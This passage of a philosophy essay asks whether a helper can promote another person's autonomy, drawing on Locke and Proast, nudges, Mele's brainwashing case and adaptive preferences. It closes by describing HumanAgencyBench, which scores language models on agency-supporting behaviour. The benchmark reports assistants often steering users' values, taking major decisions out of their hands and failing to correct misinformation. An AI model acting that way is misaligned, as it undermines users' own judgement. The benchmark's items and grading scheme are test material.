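In Kauppinen's reconstruction, the German philosopher J. G. Fichte argues that people become conscious of their own freedom only when another free being calls on them to act. Fichte calls this a *summons*. The person experiences it as a demand that she can accept or refuse, and either way she has to determine herself. This suggests how one person can prompt another to act without taking over. Kauppinen mentions a serious objection: nobody could recognise a summons without already being aware of herself as the one summoned. At most, then, the summons makes a vague self-awareness explicit. Fichte also has to explain who summoned the first human beings, and he concludes that some other rational being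 must have brought them up.

Ben can use the idea without accepting the metaphysics. He might put two sets of keys on the table, tell Ana that he isn't going to pick, and go to make tea. He has done more than stand by, because she now has to respond to something he started. This is another reason to doubt that the recipient must always initiate the process. But she could still ring her brother instead of choosing for herself.

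The claim that nobody can make another person autonomous is therefore true of the exercise of autonomy, which consists of things Ana does. Ben can neither do them for her nor guarantee that she will. The claim is false of her abilities and circumstances, much of which other people can supply. Nor does it show that Ben can't make her exercise of autonomy more likely. But he has to accept that he might do everything well and still fail. If in a year Ana has a lease, a bank account and a good idea of her own mind, and then lets a new partner decide everything, it doesn't follow that Ben helped her badly.

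## Are a person's beliefs and desires beyond a helper's reach?

If Ben makes Ana's decisions for her, they are no longer hers. But he might hope to change the beliefs and desires behind her decisions, such as her belief that she is hopeless with money or her wish to keep everyone happy. The argument that nobody can promote another person's autonomy seems to rule this out, because one of its premises is that a helper cannot act directly on another person's mental states. John Locke gave the best-known argument for a claim of this kind, though he was writing about rulers and religion.

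### Whether force can change what people believe

In *A Letter Concerning Toleration*, written around 1685 and published in 1689, Locke argued that governments should stop punishing people for belonging to the wrong church. In the central passage, which Mack quotes in *Locke on Toleration*, he says that a ruler has only outward force, but true religion consists in "the inward persuasion of the mind", and nobody can compel the understanding to believe anything. Prison and torture may change what a person does, but they don't change her judgement. *Orthodoxy, Orthopraxy, and Locke's Arguments for Toleration* (Ferg and Hall, 2022) gives the example of a parent who obeys an order to have her baby baptised without believing that baptism washes away original sin. Similarly, if Ben refused to help Ana until she said that she trusted her own judgement, she would say it, but she would trust her judgement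 no more than before.

The Oxford clergyman Jonas Proast replied in *The Argument of the Letter Concerning Toleration, Briefly Consider'd and Answer'd* (1690). He agreed that force alone cannot convince anyone, but he thought that people seldom choose a religion by examining it. They take it from their upbringing or from people they admire, grow fond of it, and then study only their own side of the controversy. Proast thought that advice and pleading would not get them to reconsider, but that a moderate penalty might, because it gives them a reason to ask whether their religion is worth the inconvenience. Once they listen, the arguments can convince them. In this way, he claimed, force can help people to the truth "indirectly and at a distance". He opposed burning, maiming and starving dissenters, partly because such cruelty makes people reject their persecutors' religion without examining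 it further.

This is a good reply to the claim that outside action cannot produce belief. Jolley (2017), in *Why Shouldn't We Compel Them to Come In*, compares it with Pascal's advice to people who want to believe in God but can't. Nobody can believe at will, but a person can go to Mass and mix with the faithful, and belief may follow. If people can do this to themselves, others can presumably arrange it for them.

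In *Locke, Toleration and the Rationality of Persecution*, Waldron (1988) revived the objection and judged Locke's argument "inadequate and unconvincing". Ferg and Hall put the objection in terms of evidence, arguing that a state that controls what its citizens read and hear can indirectly control what they believe. If the state promotes only Catholic teaching, it is unsurprising that people raised on that teaching accept it.

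Controlling evidence is more powerful, and more worrying, than the penalties Proast defended. Those penalties were meant to make people consider arguments they had ignored, while a censor prevents people from ever meeting some arguments. Both methods can change beliefs without ordering anyone to believe anything. Ana's partner may never have told her to believe that she couldn't afford to live alone, because opening the bank's letters himself and complaining about rents was enough.

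### What Locke could still say

Locke answered within three months in *A Second Letter Concerning Toleration* (1690), writing as if someone else had written the first letter. He conceded the causal point, that force might occasionally do some good indirectly, just as Christ had used clay and spittle to cure a blind man. "I grant it: Make your best of it," he wrote. Most of his reply concerns why rulers should still not use force.

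Usefulness, he argued, does not give anyone authority. A sword thrust once saved a man's life because it happened to open an abscess, but nobody would call that surgery. This answer holds whatever the truth about minds turns out to be, and it applies to helpers as much as to rulers. Even if Ben could make Ana more reflective by holding back her deposit until she had written two pages on what she wants from life, it would not follow that he may do so.

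Locke also argued that force would lead more people into error than out of it. Rulers disagree about religion, so at most a few of them can be right, and each will use penalties to send people to his own clergy. Even learned people who examine the arguments can go wrong. Locke's example is two brothers named Reynolds, one Protestant and one Catholic, who exchanged papers and converted each other. He asks which of them Proast would punish to bring him back to the truth. This is a strong argument against giving every ruler that power, but it assumes that outside pressure does affect belief, since otherwise it could not spread error. It also depends on how reliable the person applying the pressure is, and Ben is fairly reliable about damp but much less so about what Ana should care about.

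Another difficulty is that nobody can see whether a person has considered something. Locke thought the law would punish everyone outside the national church, including those who had thought hard, and spare the many inside it who had never thought at all. He compared this to punishing everyone who stammers in order to stop people swearing. His objection seems right about general laws, but a helper who knows one person well can better judge whether that person has considered something, though not perfectly.

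Finally, Locke turned Proast's point about cruelty against him by arguing that any punishment is severe if the person has done nothing wrong, so even a small fine may put people off the religion that imposes it. *Lockean toleration and the victim's perspective* argues that this was Locke's real reason for thinking that persecution fails, and that Waldron misread him. In *A Third Letter concerning Toleration* (1691), Proast insisted that moderate force succeeds often enough to be useful. Neither he nor Locke had much evidence beyond anecdote, and whether force works probably depends on the penalty and the person.

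Some recent readers think the dispute was never mainly about whether force can produce belief. *Locke and the Politics and Theology of Toleration* (Stanton, 2006) argues that everybody took for granted that force was not *sufficient* for true or sincere belief, and that Locke chiefly denied it was *necessary*. His opponents held that the Fall had left people unable to turn towards the good without direction, so rulers had to guide them as parents guide children. Locke thought people's natural abilities were adequate. If Stanton is right, the two sides disagreed largely about competence, as Ben and Ana's brother might disagree about whether Ana can manage a lease.

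Bou‐Habib (2003), in *Locke, Sincerity and the Rationality of Persecution*, reads Locke as arguing that coercion cannot give people the right *intentions*. Ferg and Hall describe a similar defence, on which a person who believes because of an incentive may lack the kind of belief that salvation requires. This is true of someone whose reason for believing remains a fine. But suppose a man goes to church only to avoid a fine, listens because he is bored, and finds the sermon convincing. He believes because of the sermon, even though the fine is why he was there to hear it. It is hard to see why his belief would have to be insincere, and Proast thought that a belief reached in this way was as true, and as acceptable to God, as any other.

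The premise that a helper cannot act directly on someone's mental states is true if it means that commands and threats cannot simply make someone believe something. But helpers can still influence beliefs and desires. For autonomy, it matters more whether an influence works through the person's judgement or bypasses it. The man in church could have found the sermon feeble. If someone had drugged him into believing it, its quality would have made no difference.

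### Arguments, information and questions

Giving someone an argument is the clearest way to influence her through her own judgement. If Ben shows Ana that the flat with the lower rent will cost more once she pays for heating, he gives her a reason, and she can check the sum. This serves the competence condition because she has to reason to follow him. It also leaves her independent, as long as she feels able to tell him he is wrong.

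But someone who gives an argument can also influence the listener in other ways. Enoch (2023), in *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy*, imagines an employer who gives staff good reasons to save for retirement, but does so in a deep voice because people are more inclined to trust one. Enoch sees no need to choose between calling this persuasion and calling it manipulation, since it is partly each. The choices it leads to are somewhat less autonomous than they would have been without the voice. Similarly, Ana may accept the sum just because Ben did it, so he would do better to hand her the calculator so she can do it herself.

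People need information to judge well. Without it, someone who reasons well can still sign a lease on a damp flat. But a helper has to choose which facts to give. If Ben describes the faults of every flat except his favourite, everything he says may be true and Ana may reason faultlessly from it, yet he will have largely settled the result by what he left out. Supplying facts therefore serves competence only if the selection is fair. Ana cannot easily check that it is, though it is easier if Ben also tells her where he got the facts.

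Asking questions looks safer because the helper asserts nothing. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, argues that a question can lead a person to change her view by her own judgment, wherever the question comes from. Suppose you think knowledge is justified true belief. Someone asks about a man who looks at his watch at noon and sees it showing noon, not realising it has stopped. His belief is true and he has a good reason for it, but most people conclude that he does not know the time, and so give up the theory. Koralus thinks the change of view is entirely theirs, even though a philosopher supplied the question.

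The theory behind this is that people's reasoning aims, at least weakly, at what Koralus calls *erotetic equilibrium*, from the Greek for "question". A judgement is in equilibrium if the person would still hold it after considering an appropriate range of further questions. She need not go through them all, since doing so would leave her unable to decide anything. Someone enjoying dinner with friends, for example, does not have to ask whether she could find even better company elsewhere. But she should respond to a relevant question when it comes up. An outside influence leaves a person's view her own if it helps her towards this kind of stability.

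A question can also have the opposite effect. Koralus describes someone in a hurry who would normally order fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby, and would still do so after long reflection. The delivery app asks whether she has seen what is most popular in her area today. Worried about missing out, she orders that instead, for a reason she would reject after a minute's thought. Whether questions help therefore depends on what the questioner is trying to do. Koralus's model is a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure a student has faced the main difficulties and whose own opinion the student may never discover. The tutorial can succeed even if the two end up disagreeing. Koralus proposes that artificial assistants should work in this way, under their users' control, but he has not tested this design.

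Ben could use the model now by asking Ana questions that help her find out what she thinks, such as "Which of these would you be sorry to lose?", rather than questions that convey his own opinion, such as "Wouldn't you rather be near your sister?" It is harder to say who decides which further questions are appropriate. Koralus says that nobody can settle this once and for all, and he relies on communities of truth-seekers to work out over time which questions matter. That may be good enough in science, but it is less reassuring for someone whose community has never thought to ask why a wife's job should matter less than her husband's. She might still defer to her husband after considering every question that anyone around her thinks worth asking. Questioning thus helps people to meet a competence condition, and may reveal whether a desire is really theirs, but it can miss the influences they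 share with everyone they know.

### Nudges

A *nudge* uses what psychologists know about behaviour to change how people encounter a choice, without removing options or making them noticeably harder or more expensive to choose. The standard example is an employer who enrols everyone in a pension scheme unless they tick a box to opt out. Researchers dispute how well nudges work. Koralus cites researchers who found no evidence that they work after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results, while Enoch assumes for the sake of argument that they work when people use them well.

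Even then, it is hard to say how a nudge affects someone's autonomy. Enoch imagines that he keeps kosher but tends to give in when he sees bacon. The owner of the cafeteria where he eats knows that people tend to take whatever is at eye level, and so puts the bacon somewhere else. Enoch can still take it, so he keeps his sovereignty, and he eats in line with his deep commitments, so he has non-alienation too. Yet his autonomy still seems to lack something.

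Enoch suggests that the two values are no longer connected. An archer who shoots well but hits the target only because of a lucky gust has both skill and success, but the skill does not explain the success. The full ideal of autonomy requires that kind of connection: a person must live by her commitments *because* she had the say. If nobody nudged the diner, we can explain why he didn't take the bacon by saying that it was his choice and he keeps kosher. If the owner nudged him, a good explanation has to mention where the owner put the bacon.

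On this account, the damage to autonomy comes in degrees. A default that hardly anybody resists explains more of a person's choice than one that many people ignore, so it takes away more of the person's achievement. The owner's intention matters too. If the bacon is below eye level for no particular reason, its position usually isn't worth mentioning in explaining the choice. On Enoch's view, even nudges that people know about or set up for themselves reduce their autonomy a little, though he does not think this always makes the nudges wrong. That depends on what the people involved owe each other. For example, someone who always waits until after a good dinner to discuss holidays with a partner, because the partner gives in more easily then, may be treating the partner worse than they should.

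The account has trouble with plain information. If a friend tells Enoch that a dish contains bacon, a good explanation of why he didn't eat it would mention the friend. Enoch agrees that the friend did not harm his autonomy, and points out that information feeds into a person's reasoning rather than bypassing it. This is plausible, but it is a different condition from the one about explanation. It suggests that much of what is wrong with nudges is that they bypass judgement, and that the broken connection is partly a symptom of this. Self-nudges support the same conclusion. If someone who knows that he spends on impulse arranges for his rent to go out on payday, his own judgement about his weakness explains why he pays on time, and he seems to lose very little autonomy.

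Defenders of nudges, such as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, reply that nudges are unavoidable, since something on a shelf has to be at eye level. Koralus answers that people would make many choices the same way however the options were framed, and that an arrangement nobody designed differs from one a planner built to steer people, as an old town that grew gradually differs from a planned one. Ben has to put some flat first on his list, but his reason for choosing it doesn't have to be that he wants Ana to take it. He can also ask her how she would like the list sorted.

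Koralus also worries about how nudges affect people's competence over time. Until the 1990s, many employees had pensions that required no decisions from them, so it was sensible to take whatever the employer offered. When those schemes disappeared, people who had never needed to plan were poorly prepared to start. A good default may leave people equally unprepared if circumstances change again. So a nudge can harm a person in two ways: it partly explains her choice now, and it deprives her of practice that she will need later. Neither harm matters much if the decision is trivial and will never recur.

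### Deception, therapy and drugs

Deception uses a person's judgement against her. If Ben tells Ana that the damp flat is no longer available when it is, she may reason well and still decide from a false picture of her options. He undermines the competence condition by giving her false information, and he also violates her independence. Both points hold even if she would have hated the flat.

Kind lies about the person herself are more tempting. Suppose Ana handles a viewing badly and Ben tells her that she was superb. Her confidence may rise, though the lie alone cannot give her the *justified* self-trust that Carolyn McLeod requires. But the confidence may lead her to practise, which could make it justified. Ben would then have helped her indirectly, but she might discover the lie and stop believing his honest praise too.

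Therapy uses several of these means. When a therapist helps Ana see how she came to defer to people, this works much as questioning does, and it bears on authenticity because she can now decide whether to disown the habit. Practising small refusals until they stop frightening her works differently, because repetition changes the fear without any argument having to persuade her. But if she understands the method and has chosen it, she is still directing the process by her own judgement, even though her judgement alone does not produce the change.

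A drug can change how a person thinks without giving her reasons, and whether it helps or harms her autonomy depends on its effects. A sedative that made Ana agreeable would damage her ability to decide. If she had a depression that made every flat look equally pointless, an effective treatment might restore that ability. So an influence that bypasses a person's judgement on one occasion can still improve her later judgement. Whether it can also give her values that are her own is more doubtful.

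### Two philosophers with the same values

The philosopher Alfred Mele tests this with a story in *Autonomous Agents* (1995). Ann is an extremely hard-working philosopher who values her work above almost everything else. She developed these values in the ordinary way. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but cares about other things too, and spends less time on philosophy. Their dean wants more publications, so he hires brainwashers who, without Beth's knowledge, erase the values that compete with her work and give her values like Ann's. Beth wakes up as devoted to philosophy as Ann, and when she reflects on her new life, she endorses it.

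Mele concludes that Ann is autonomous with respect to these values and that Beth is not. Since the two women now have the same attitudes and abilities, the difference must lie in how they came to have them. The brainwashers bypassed Beth's capacity to control her own mental life, and nothing like that happened to Ann.

Non-historical theories, which look only at a person's present state, have to treat Ann and Beth alike. On Frankfurt's theory, Beth's desires are her own because she identifies with them and is satisfied with them. This is hard to accept on the morning after the brainwashing, but it can be defended. Ann did not choose her upbringing, and if her parents had praised her only when she was reading, her values might also come largely from something she never controlled. A defender of Frankfurt could say that what troubles us is the terrible wrong the dean did to Beth by destroying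 her old values, and that this wrong doesn't show that she lacks autonomy now.

Theories with a historical condition can usually explain the difference, though not always easily. Beth clearly fails Dworkin's condition, because the brainwashers manipulated her. But she may pass Christman's, since she might not feel alienated from her devotion to philosophy even after considering how she acquired it. If the brainwashers were thorough, she may think the dean rescued her from a wasted life, because she would judge his methods by the values he had implanted. Requiring undistorted reflection would exclude her only if Christman could say why the implanted values distort her reflection while Ann's upbringing does not distort Ann's. Mele's answer looks better here, because the brainwashing bypassed Beth's capacity to assess and revise her values, whereas Ann could use that capacity as she acquired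 hers, at least once she was old enough.

Suppose that Beth learns what happened, spends ten years comparing her life with other people's, and keeps the values even though she could have given them up. It seems strange to say that they can never become hers. If the brainwashers had made it impossible for her to give them up, the ten years would count for much less. This difference may be the most useful part of the story for helpers, because everyone starts out with values that somebody else encouraged. A good parent can leave a person able to examine those values and drop them, which Beth's dean did not do.

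### When nobody chose the cure

The dean's intervention gave Beth values without her agreement. Suppose instead that an intervention only removes an obstacle. Dora spends four hours a day checking her locks. She knows they are shut, hates the compulsion, and has lost two jobs because of it. Then a drug she takes for an unrelated illness happens to end the compulsion. She did not choose this change or reason her way to it.

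Dora is now more autonomous on both historical and non-historical theories. On Frankfurt's theory, she used to be moved by a desire she rejected, and she is now moved by desires she accepts. On Christman's, her remaining values have the same history as before, and she would hardly feel alienated from the loss of her compulsion if she considered how it happened. Mele's worry about bypassing barely applies, since the drug gave her no new values. So a change can make someone more autonomous even if she neither chose it nor reasoned her way to it.

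The theories disagree if Dora did not mind the compulsion. Suppose she regards checking as part of being a careful person and is proud of it. Frankfurt's theory then implies that the drug has taken away a desire that was hers, much as the brainwashers did to Beth. A theory based on competence might still count her as more autonomous, because she can now leave the house when she has reason to. On a historical theory, the answer depends on how she came to be proud of checking. If she developed that pride only to make a miserable habit bearable, she may lose it when she learns this.

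Suppose a treatment makes someone better at remembering evidence and noticing contradictions, and she later changes some of her values as a result. Competence theories count this as a gain in autonomy. Historical theories can agree, because the new values come from her own reflection. Her lack of consent to the treatment would not settle the matter, since learning to talk or count doesn't make children less autonomous even though they never consent to it. But a supposed improvement in reasoning can include a change in values. If a treatment made Ana give much more weight to money she would receive in thirty years, its makers might call this better reasoning, and she might reasonably say that they had changed what she cares about. One test is whether the treatment leaves open what she will conclude.

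The theories disagree most clearly about JoJo, the tyrant's son who wholeheartedly shares his father's cruelty. Suppose a treatment enabled him to see that other people's suffering matters. On Knutzen's view, JoJo would gain a capacity that autonomy requires. Frankfurt's view implies that he already governed himself fully and that the treatment would give him a conflict he never had. JoJo would probably have passed Christman's test before the treatment too, since he admires his father and would not mind having learnt from him. There may be excellent reasons to treat JoJo on any of these views, but only some of the views allow us to say that we would be doing it for his autonomy.

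What a helper may do is a separate question. Suppose Ben learns that the drug stops compulsive checking and slips it into Dora's tea without asking her. If she hated the compulsion, the effect on her later life is the same as when the compulsion stopped by accident, and she is better able to live by her own values. But whether to take the drug was her decision, and Ben made it for her. Dora could reasonably be glad of the result and still be furious with him.

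## How could a helper tell whether someone has become more autonomous?

Dora hated her compulsion and said so, which made it fairly easy to tell that she was more autonomous without it. Ana's case is harder. Suppose that a year after leaving, she gives up her flat and moves back in with her partner. He has agreed to put her name on the tenancy, and she will keep her own bank account. She tells Ben that she has thought about it and this is what she wants.

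All of this fits two different stories. In one, Ana has found that she can live alone, but she misses him. She has decided what she will put up with this time and would leave again if he broke his word. In the other, she feels guilty whenever she pictures him eating alone, and one unpaid bill has convinced her that she will never cope by herself. On Oshana's theory, Ana is about equally autonomous in both stories because she has the same power over her life, and Ben could learn most of what he needs from the lease and the bank statements. On nearly every other theory, Ben would have to know why she went back.

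He could also make the opposite mistake. If Ana stays away from her partner because she can't bear to disappoint Ben, he may count this as a success. Deci, Ryan and Williams (1996) describe a student who works very hard for a biology exam, to the delight of anyone watching. She explains that she felt she had no choice, because she had to prove herself and live up to her family's standards. Nobody forced her to study, but she did it out of duty, with no sense of doing it for herself.

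### Wanting less because less is available

An honest conversation would probably reveal which of the two stories about Ana is true, but it might not help with a third, in which she feels neither guilty nor afraid. During years when deciding anything for herself led to trouble, she came to prefer living with someone who decides for her, and she now prefers it even to a good flat near her sister. Philosophers call a preference *adaptive* if a person has it because the alternative was out of reach. The standard example is the fox who cannot get at the grapes and concludes that he doesn't want them.

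Enoch argues that whether a preference is adaptive depends on what the person prefers the option *to*, and that many supposed examples are not adaptive. He imagines a teenager who would most like to be a composer, then a philosopher, then a lawyer. She discovers that she has too little musical talent and chooses philosophy. If she merely prefers philosophy to law, her preferences have not changed. Her preference has adapted only if she now thinks she would choose philosophy even if she could be a great composer. If Ana prefers her partner to another winter in temporary accommodation, she may likewise just be taking the better of two bad options, and Ben should look for a third option.

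Enoch thinks adapting one's preferences is usually irrational in some way. The fox has learned nothing new about the grapes, and has stopped wanting them only because wanting them was painful. But adapting can be wise, and for people living under oppression it may be a way to survive. Enoch also denies that this kind of irrationality makes a preference any less the person's own.

Pettigrew (2024), in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, sets out a familiar objection to the view that all adaptive preferences lack autonomy. Everyone has limited options, including the most privileged, and most people come to value some of what they can get more than they otherwise would. If the view were right, hardly anyone would act autonomously, and Ben would have as much reason to doubt the autonomy of his own career choice as that of Ana's return.

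Enoch therefore picks out a narrower group. His sufficient condition is that a preference is less than fully autonomous if it was shaped, in the appropriate way, by unjust conditions that violate the person's own rights or entitlements. His main example is a woman in a strongly patriarchal society who starves herself so that her husband and sons can eat more than they need. She may endorse this wholeheartedly, but Enoch thinks her endorsement may only show how deep the oppression goes. The teenager does not meet the condition because nobody wronged her by giving her too little musical talent. The fox does not meet it either, unless the grapes were rightfully his and somebody took them away.

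The words "in the appropriate way" exclude some cases. If a kidnapper locks Enoch in a room with a piano and Enoch comes to love playing it, the injustice is part of the history of his preference, but his love of the piano has little to do with the room being a prison. The condition also allows for degrees, since injustices vary in how serious they are and in how much of a preference they explain. Enoch accepts that someone can later make such a preference her own, perhaps by understanding where it came from and endorsing it, but he admits that he cannot say exactly what this takes.

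Pettigrew replies with two counterexamples. In the first, a gay man in a severely homophobic society values self-sufficiency but cannot end the persecution alone, so he grudgingly joins a group of activists. In time he comes to prefer working with them, and would do so even if he could succeed by himself. Oppression directly shaped this preference, but Pettigrew hesitates to call it non-autonomous. In the second, a society believes that men are naturally wise, so it lets boys do as they please but corrects girls when they are selfish or cruel. This unjust system leaves the girls with better values than the boys, yet it seems odd to say that these values are not their own.

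Enoch could answer the first case by saying that the activist has made the preference his own. This is plausible, but it makes the condition less useful to helpers, because knowing that someone suffered injustice is no longer enough to tell whether their preference is autonomous. Ben would also have to know how she has since responded to the injustice. The second case is harder for Enoch, since the women may never have reflected on their upbringing.

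Pettigrew's other objection is that the account may be circular. Suppose a society offers women only caring roles and men only self-interested ones, and each group comes to want, within reasonable limits, what it gets. Whether this is oppressive seems to depend partly on whether the women's preferences are really their own, but on Enoch's account that depends on whether the society is oppressive. There may then be no fact of the matter, even for someone who knew everything about the society. Enoch says that we can often rely on obvious injustices without a full theory of justice. This seems enough in Ana's case, since her partner wronged her by controlling her money, whatever she came to prefer.

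Even so, Ben would have to work out how much of Ana's wish to return comes from those years. Enoch grants that it is very hard to know which description fits a particular case, and that the inquiry needed to find out may be morally unacceptable. For example, it would be wrong for Ben to interrogate Ana about her marriage before agreeing to forward her post.

### Claiming to know someone's real self

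Isaiah Berlin described a further danger in his lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958). People often speak of a divided self, in which a "real" or rational self ought to rule over impulse. Berlin thought this metaphor was harmless in itself but dangerous when somebody else claims to speak for the real self. A ruler can then ignore what people actually want and bully them in the name of what they would want if they were wiser, which Berlin called a "monstrous impersonation".

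He did not deny that people can be mistaken about their own good, or that coercion sometimes benefits them. He objected to the further claim that, because it benefits them, they have really willed it and so are not being coerced. Ben would make this mistake if he told himself that the real Ana wanted to stay away, and that he was only carrying out her wishes by hiding her partner's letters. If he must hide the letters, he should at least admit that he is overriding her.

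Berlin's warning is compatible with Enoch's account, on which a preference can have an autonomy deficit while the person keeps her sovereignty over the choice. But it suggests that Ben should be able to name something Ana could say or do that would persuade him her choice was her own. If he treats her doubts as proof that she is under her partner's influence, and her confidence as proof that the influence is strong, nothing she says can count as evidence that the choice was hers. On Jaworska's reading of Lazaroff, the surgeon may have mistaken a deep attachment for a lapse, which is another reason for caution.

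### Asking people

The simplest way to learn whether Ana feels more in charge of her life is to ask her. She knows things about her reasons that Ben can't observe, and asking treats her as someone whose view counts. Surveys often measure this sense of control with a "ladder" question, in which people say which rung they stand on. A sense of control is close to what Benson cares about, but a person can mistakenly feel in control.

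Answers may also change for reasons unrelated to control. Ana might choose a higher rung because she is cheerful or wants to please Ben. If his help has taught her to notice how often she defers, she might choose a lower rung than last year even though she now defers less.

Psychologists have more elaborate questionnaires, many of them based on *self-determination theory*. Ryan and Deci (2022) write in *Self-Determination Theory* that a person acts autonomously when she acts "with a full sense of volition, endorsement, and choice", and that her behaviour is *controlled* when she feels pressured into it. In this theory, "autonomy" roughly means a felt sense of acting willingly, not independence. Ryan and Deci say that people can be autonomously dependent on their partners. Similarly, Ana could willingly let her sister do her tax return. Weinstein, Przybylski and Ryan (2012) add that people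 can also be forced to depend on others.

The pressure can come from inside the person. Ryan and Deci arrange motives by how far the person has made them her own:

- *External*: she acts for a reward or to avoid punishment.
- *Introjected*: she acts to avoid guilt or disapproval, or to gain esteem.
- *Identified*: she consciously accepts that the action is worthwhile.
- *Integrated*: she accepts this, and it fits with her other values and needs.
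- *Intrinsic*: she finds the activity itself interesting or enjoyable.

This improves on asking whether anybody made Ana go back. If she went back out of guilt, her motive was introjected, and the theory can explain why she was not fully willing even though nobody threatened her.

The psychologists behind the theory, Ryan, Deci and colleagues (2021), call autonomy a form of functioning that appears in physiology, brain activity and behaviour as well as in feelings. But the usual questionnaires rely on people's reports of their reasons. Bradshaw and Ryan (*Autonomy Deeply Considered*) think a few such questions often work well, though they accept that the questions cannot capture everything the theory means by autonomy.

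### Turning reasons into a score

The *Relative Autonomy Index* combines a person's reasons for doing something into one number. In the version for schoolchildren, which *The Self-Regulation Questionnaires* (2022) reproduces, pupils rate 32 reasons for things like doing homework, from 1 ("not at all true") to 4 ("very true"). The reasons include "Because it's fun" and "Because I'll get in trouble if I don't". A researcher averages the ratings for each kind of motive and calculates:

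2 × intrinsic + identified − introjected − 2 × external

Development researchers have adapted the index because the usual surveys record only who makes a decision. Such surveys cannot distinguish a woman who is shut out of decisions about large purchases from one who is happy to leave them to somebody else. Vaz, Pratley and Alkire (2015), in *Measuring Women's Autonomy in Chad Using the Relative Autonomy Index*, used three kinds of motive, combining the identified and intrinsic ones as "autonomous":

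3 × autonomous − introjected − 2 × external

They illustrate the scoring with Miriam, whose family pushed her to take a factory job. She finds the work dull and dangerous and does it only for the salary and her family's approval. Her score is (3 × 1) − 3 − (2 × 4) = −8, on a scale from −9 to +9. The table adds invented cases for comparison.

| Person | External | Introjected | Autonomous | Index |
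|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miriam | 4 | 3 | 1 | −8 |
| Ana, returning from guilt | 3 | 4 | 2 | −4 |
| Ana, returning after weighing it up | 1 | 2 | 4 | +8 |
| The Deferential Wife | 1 | 1 | 4 | +9 |
| Someone with every motive strongly | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Someone with hardly any motive | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The index distinguishes the two stories about Ana, which her behaviour did not. But the Deferential Wife gets the highest possible score, because she wholeheartedly endorses deferring. The index therefore measures something close to Frankfurt's idea of autonomy and misses the same cases. Ana in the third story, whose preference has adapted, would also score very high. And someone torn between strong motives gets the same score as someone who barely cares. Researchers can avoid this last problem by reporting each kind of motive separately. *A review and empirical comparison of motivation scoring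 methods* (Howard, Gagné and colleagues, 2020) compares this method with several others.

A 2012 national survey in Chad raises similar doubts. Vaz and colleagues used its data on 6,232 women and 3,365 men, which covered activities such as housework, paid work and joining groups. On average, women scored lower on the index than men in every area compared except making large household purchases. The index had no significant correlation with people's answers to a ladder question about their agency, in any area or for either sex. Vaz and colleagues conclude that the index supplies information that the ladder misses. They may be right, but the lack of correlation could also mean that one of the two measures is poor.

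Among men without jobs, those who scored as more autonomous about not working tended to be less satisfied with their lives and their dignity. Vaz and colleagues suggest that men who have been out of work for a long time may adapt to it. If so, these men scored as more autonomous because they had resigned themselves to not working.

Motives were also hard to tell apart. Vaz and colleagues found no clear statistical difference between external and introjected motives, so they merged them for most of their analysis. They had classed "I will get a benefit or a reward" as an external motive, but in several areas people's answers to it correlated with their answers about autonomous motives, so they dropped it in those areas. External and autonomous motives can overlap. A mother who works for wages so that her daughter can stay at school is working both for a reward and for something she values.

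In principle, researchers could catch some adaptation by examining people's surroundings as well as their reasons. Prasad-Aleyamma and Dutta (2026), in *Developing an Instrument to Measure Autonomy*, examined both in a sample of 600 middle- and high-income households in Delhi. They asked married women why they did things such as taking a job or asking permission to go out. Alongside the index, they built an "ambient" measure of each woman's family, friends and use of resources, which covers some of what relational theorists care about. If a woman scores +8 for asking permission and nobody in her family would let her go out without it, a researcher at least has a reason to look further.

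### Testing competence and waiting to see

Tests of decision-making competence measure a different condition. Thomas Grisso and Paul Appelbaum developed the best-known kind of interview in the 1990s, for medical decisions. An assessor explains a patient's illness and the possible treatments, then rates whether the patient understands the information, sees that it applies to her, reasons about the options and can state a choice. Ben could similarly ask Ana to explain her lease in her own words.

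This test can show that Ana is able to make a particular decision. It reveals little about whether the values behind the decision are hers, since someone brainwashed like Beth would presumably pass. It also doesn't show whether Ana will use that ability. She might explain the lease perfectly to Ben and still sign whatever her brother gives her the next day.

A helper can learn whether someone exercises their autonomy by seeing what they do after the help has stopped. If Ana still compares prices and argues with her landlord six months after Ben has closed her file, she is not doing it just to please him and does not need him beside her. This is probably the best evidence that her competence has lasted.

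But it is weaker evidence about her reasons. Psychologists often measure interest by ending a task and secretly watching whether people carry on with it in their free time. *Ego-involved persistence* (1991) reports experiments in which some participants carried on because their self-esteem was at stake, without reporting the enjoyment or sense of choice that usually goes with real interest. In one experiment, they tended to persist longer than people absorbed in the task itself when they had received no feedback, but to stop sooner when they had been praised. This suggests they were trying to prove something and stopped once they had. Ana might keep immaculate accounts for the same reason.

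If Ana stops managing her accounts, that does not show that the help failed either. She may hand them to her sister because she has learned to do them and now knows that she would rather not. Ben would understand more if he knew what she did and why, and could see how she responded when something changed. For example, if her partner breaks his promise about the bank account, Ana will probably leave or make him keep it if she weighed up her decision to return, but she may excuse him if she returned from guilt. Excusing him would not prove that she returned from guilt, though, because people who chose freely also forgive each other. And if returning was a mistake, it may have harmed her badly by the time Ben sees how she responds.

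### Judging the helper instead

Ben can avoid some of these problems by examining his own conduct. Even if he never learns why Ana went back, he can know whether he told her about every suitable flat, corrected her mistake about housing benefit, and left the decision to her. Someone else could check most of this from his files.

Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues tried this approach on artificial assistants in *HumanAgencyBench* (September 2025). They rated 25 language models on six kinds of behaviour that they think support a person's agency. They define agency as the capacity to shape one's future willingly by acting in one's environment, which is closer to minimal free agency than to most theories of fuller autonomy.

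For each behaviour, a language model (GPT-4.1) wrote 3,000 messages from imaginary users. The researchers used the same model to rate the messages for quality, then kept 500 varied ones. Each assistant answered all 500, and a second model (o3) graded each answer by starting at ten points and making deductions from a fixed list. In one test, a statistics student asks for guidance about a puzzling result but doesn't want a direct explanation. An assistant loses seven points for giving the solution and four for failing to ask guiding questions. One model suggested an experiment the student could run and scored ten, while another explained the answer and scored zero.

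The table shows average scores for the models tested then. Developers have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

| Behaviour | What the assistant should do | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Ask for important information the user left out | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Help the user act on an unusual value, such as a love of palindromes, without steering them towards money or other conventional benefits | 42.1% |
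| Correct misinformation | Point out a false claim without being asked | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Leave a major life decision to the user | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Guide the user without giving the answer away | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Decline to act as, say, a romantic partner or financial adviser | 33.0% |

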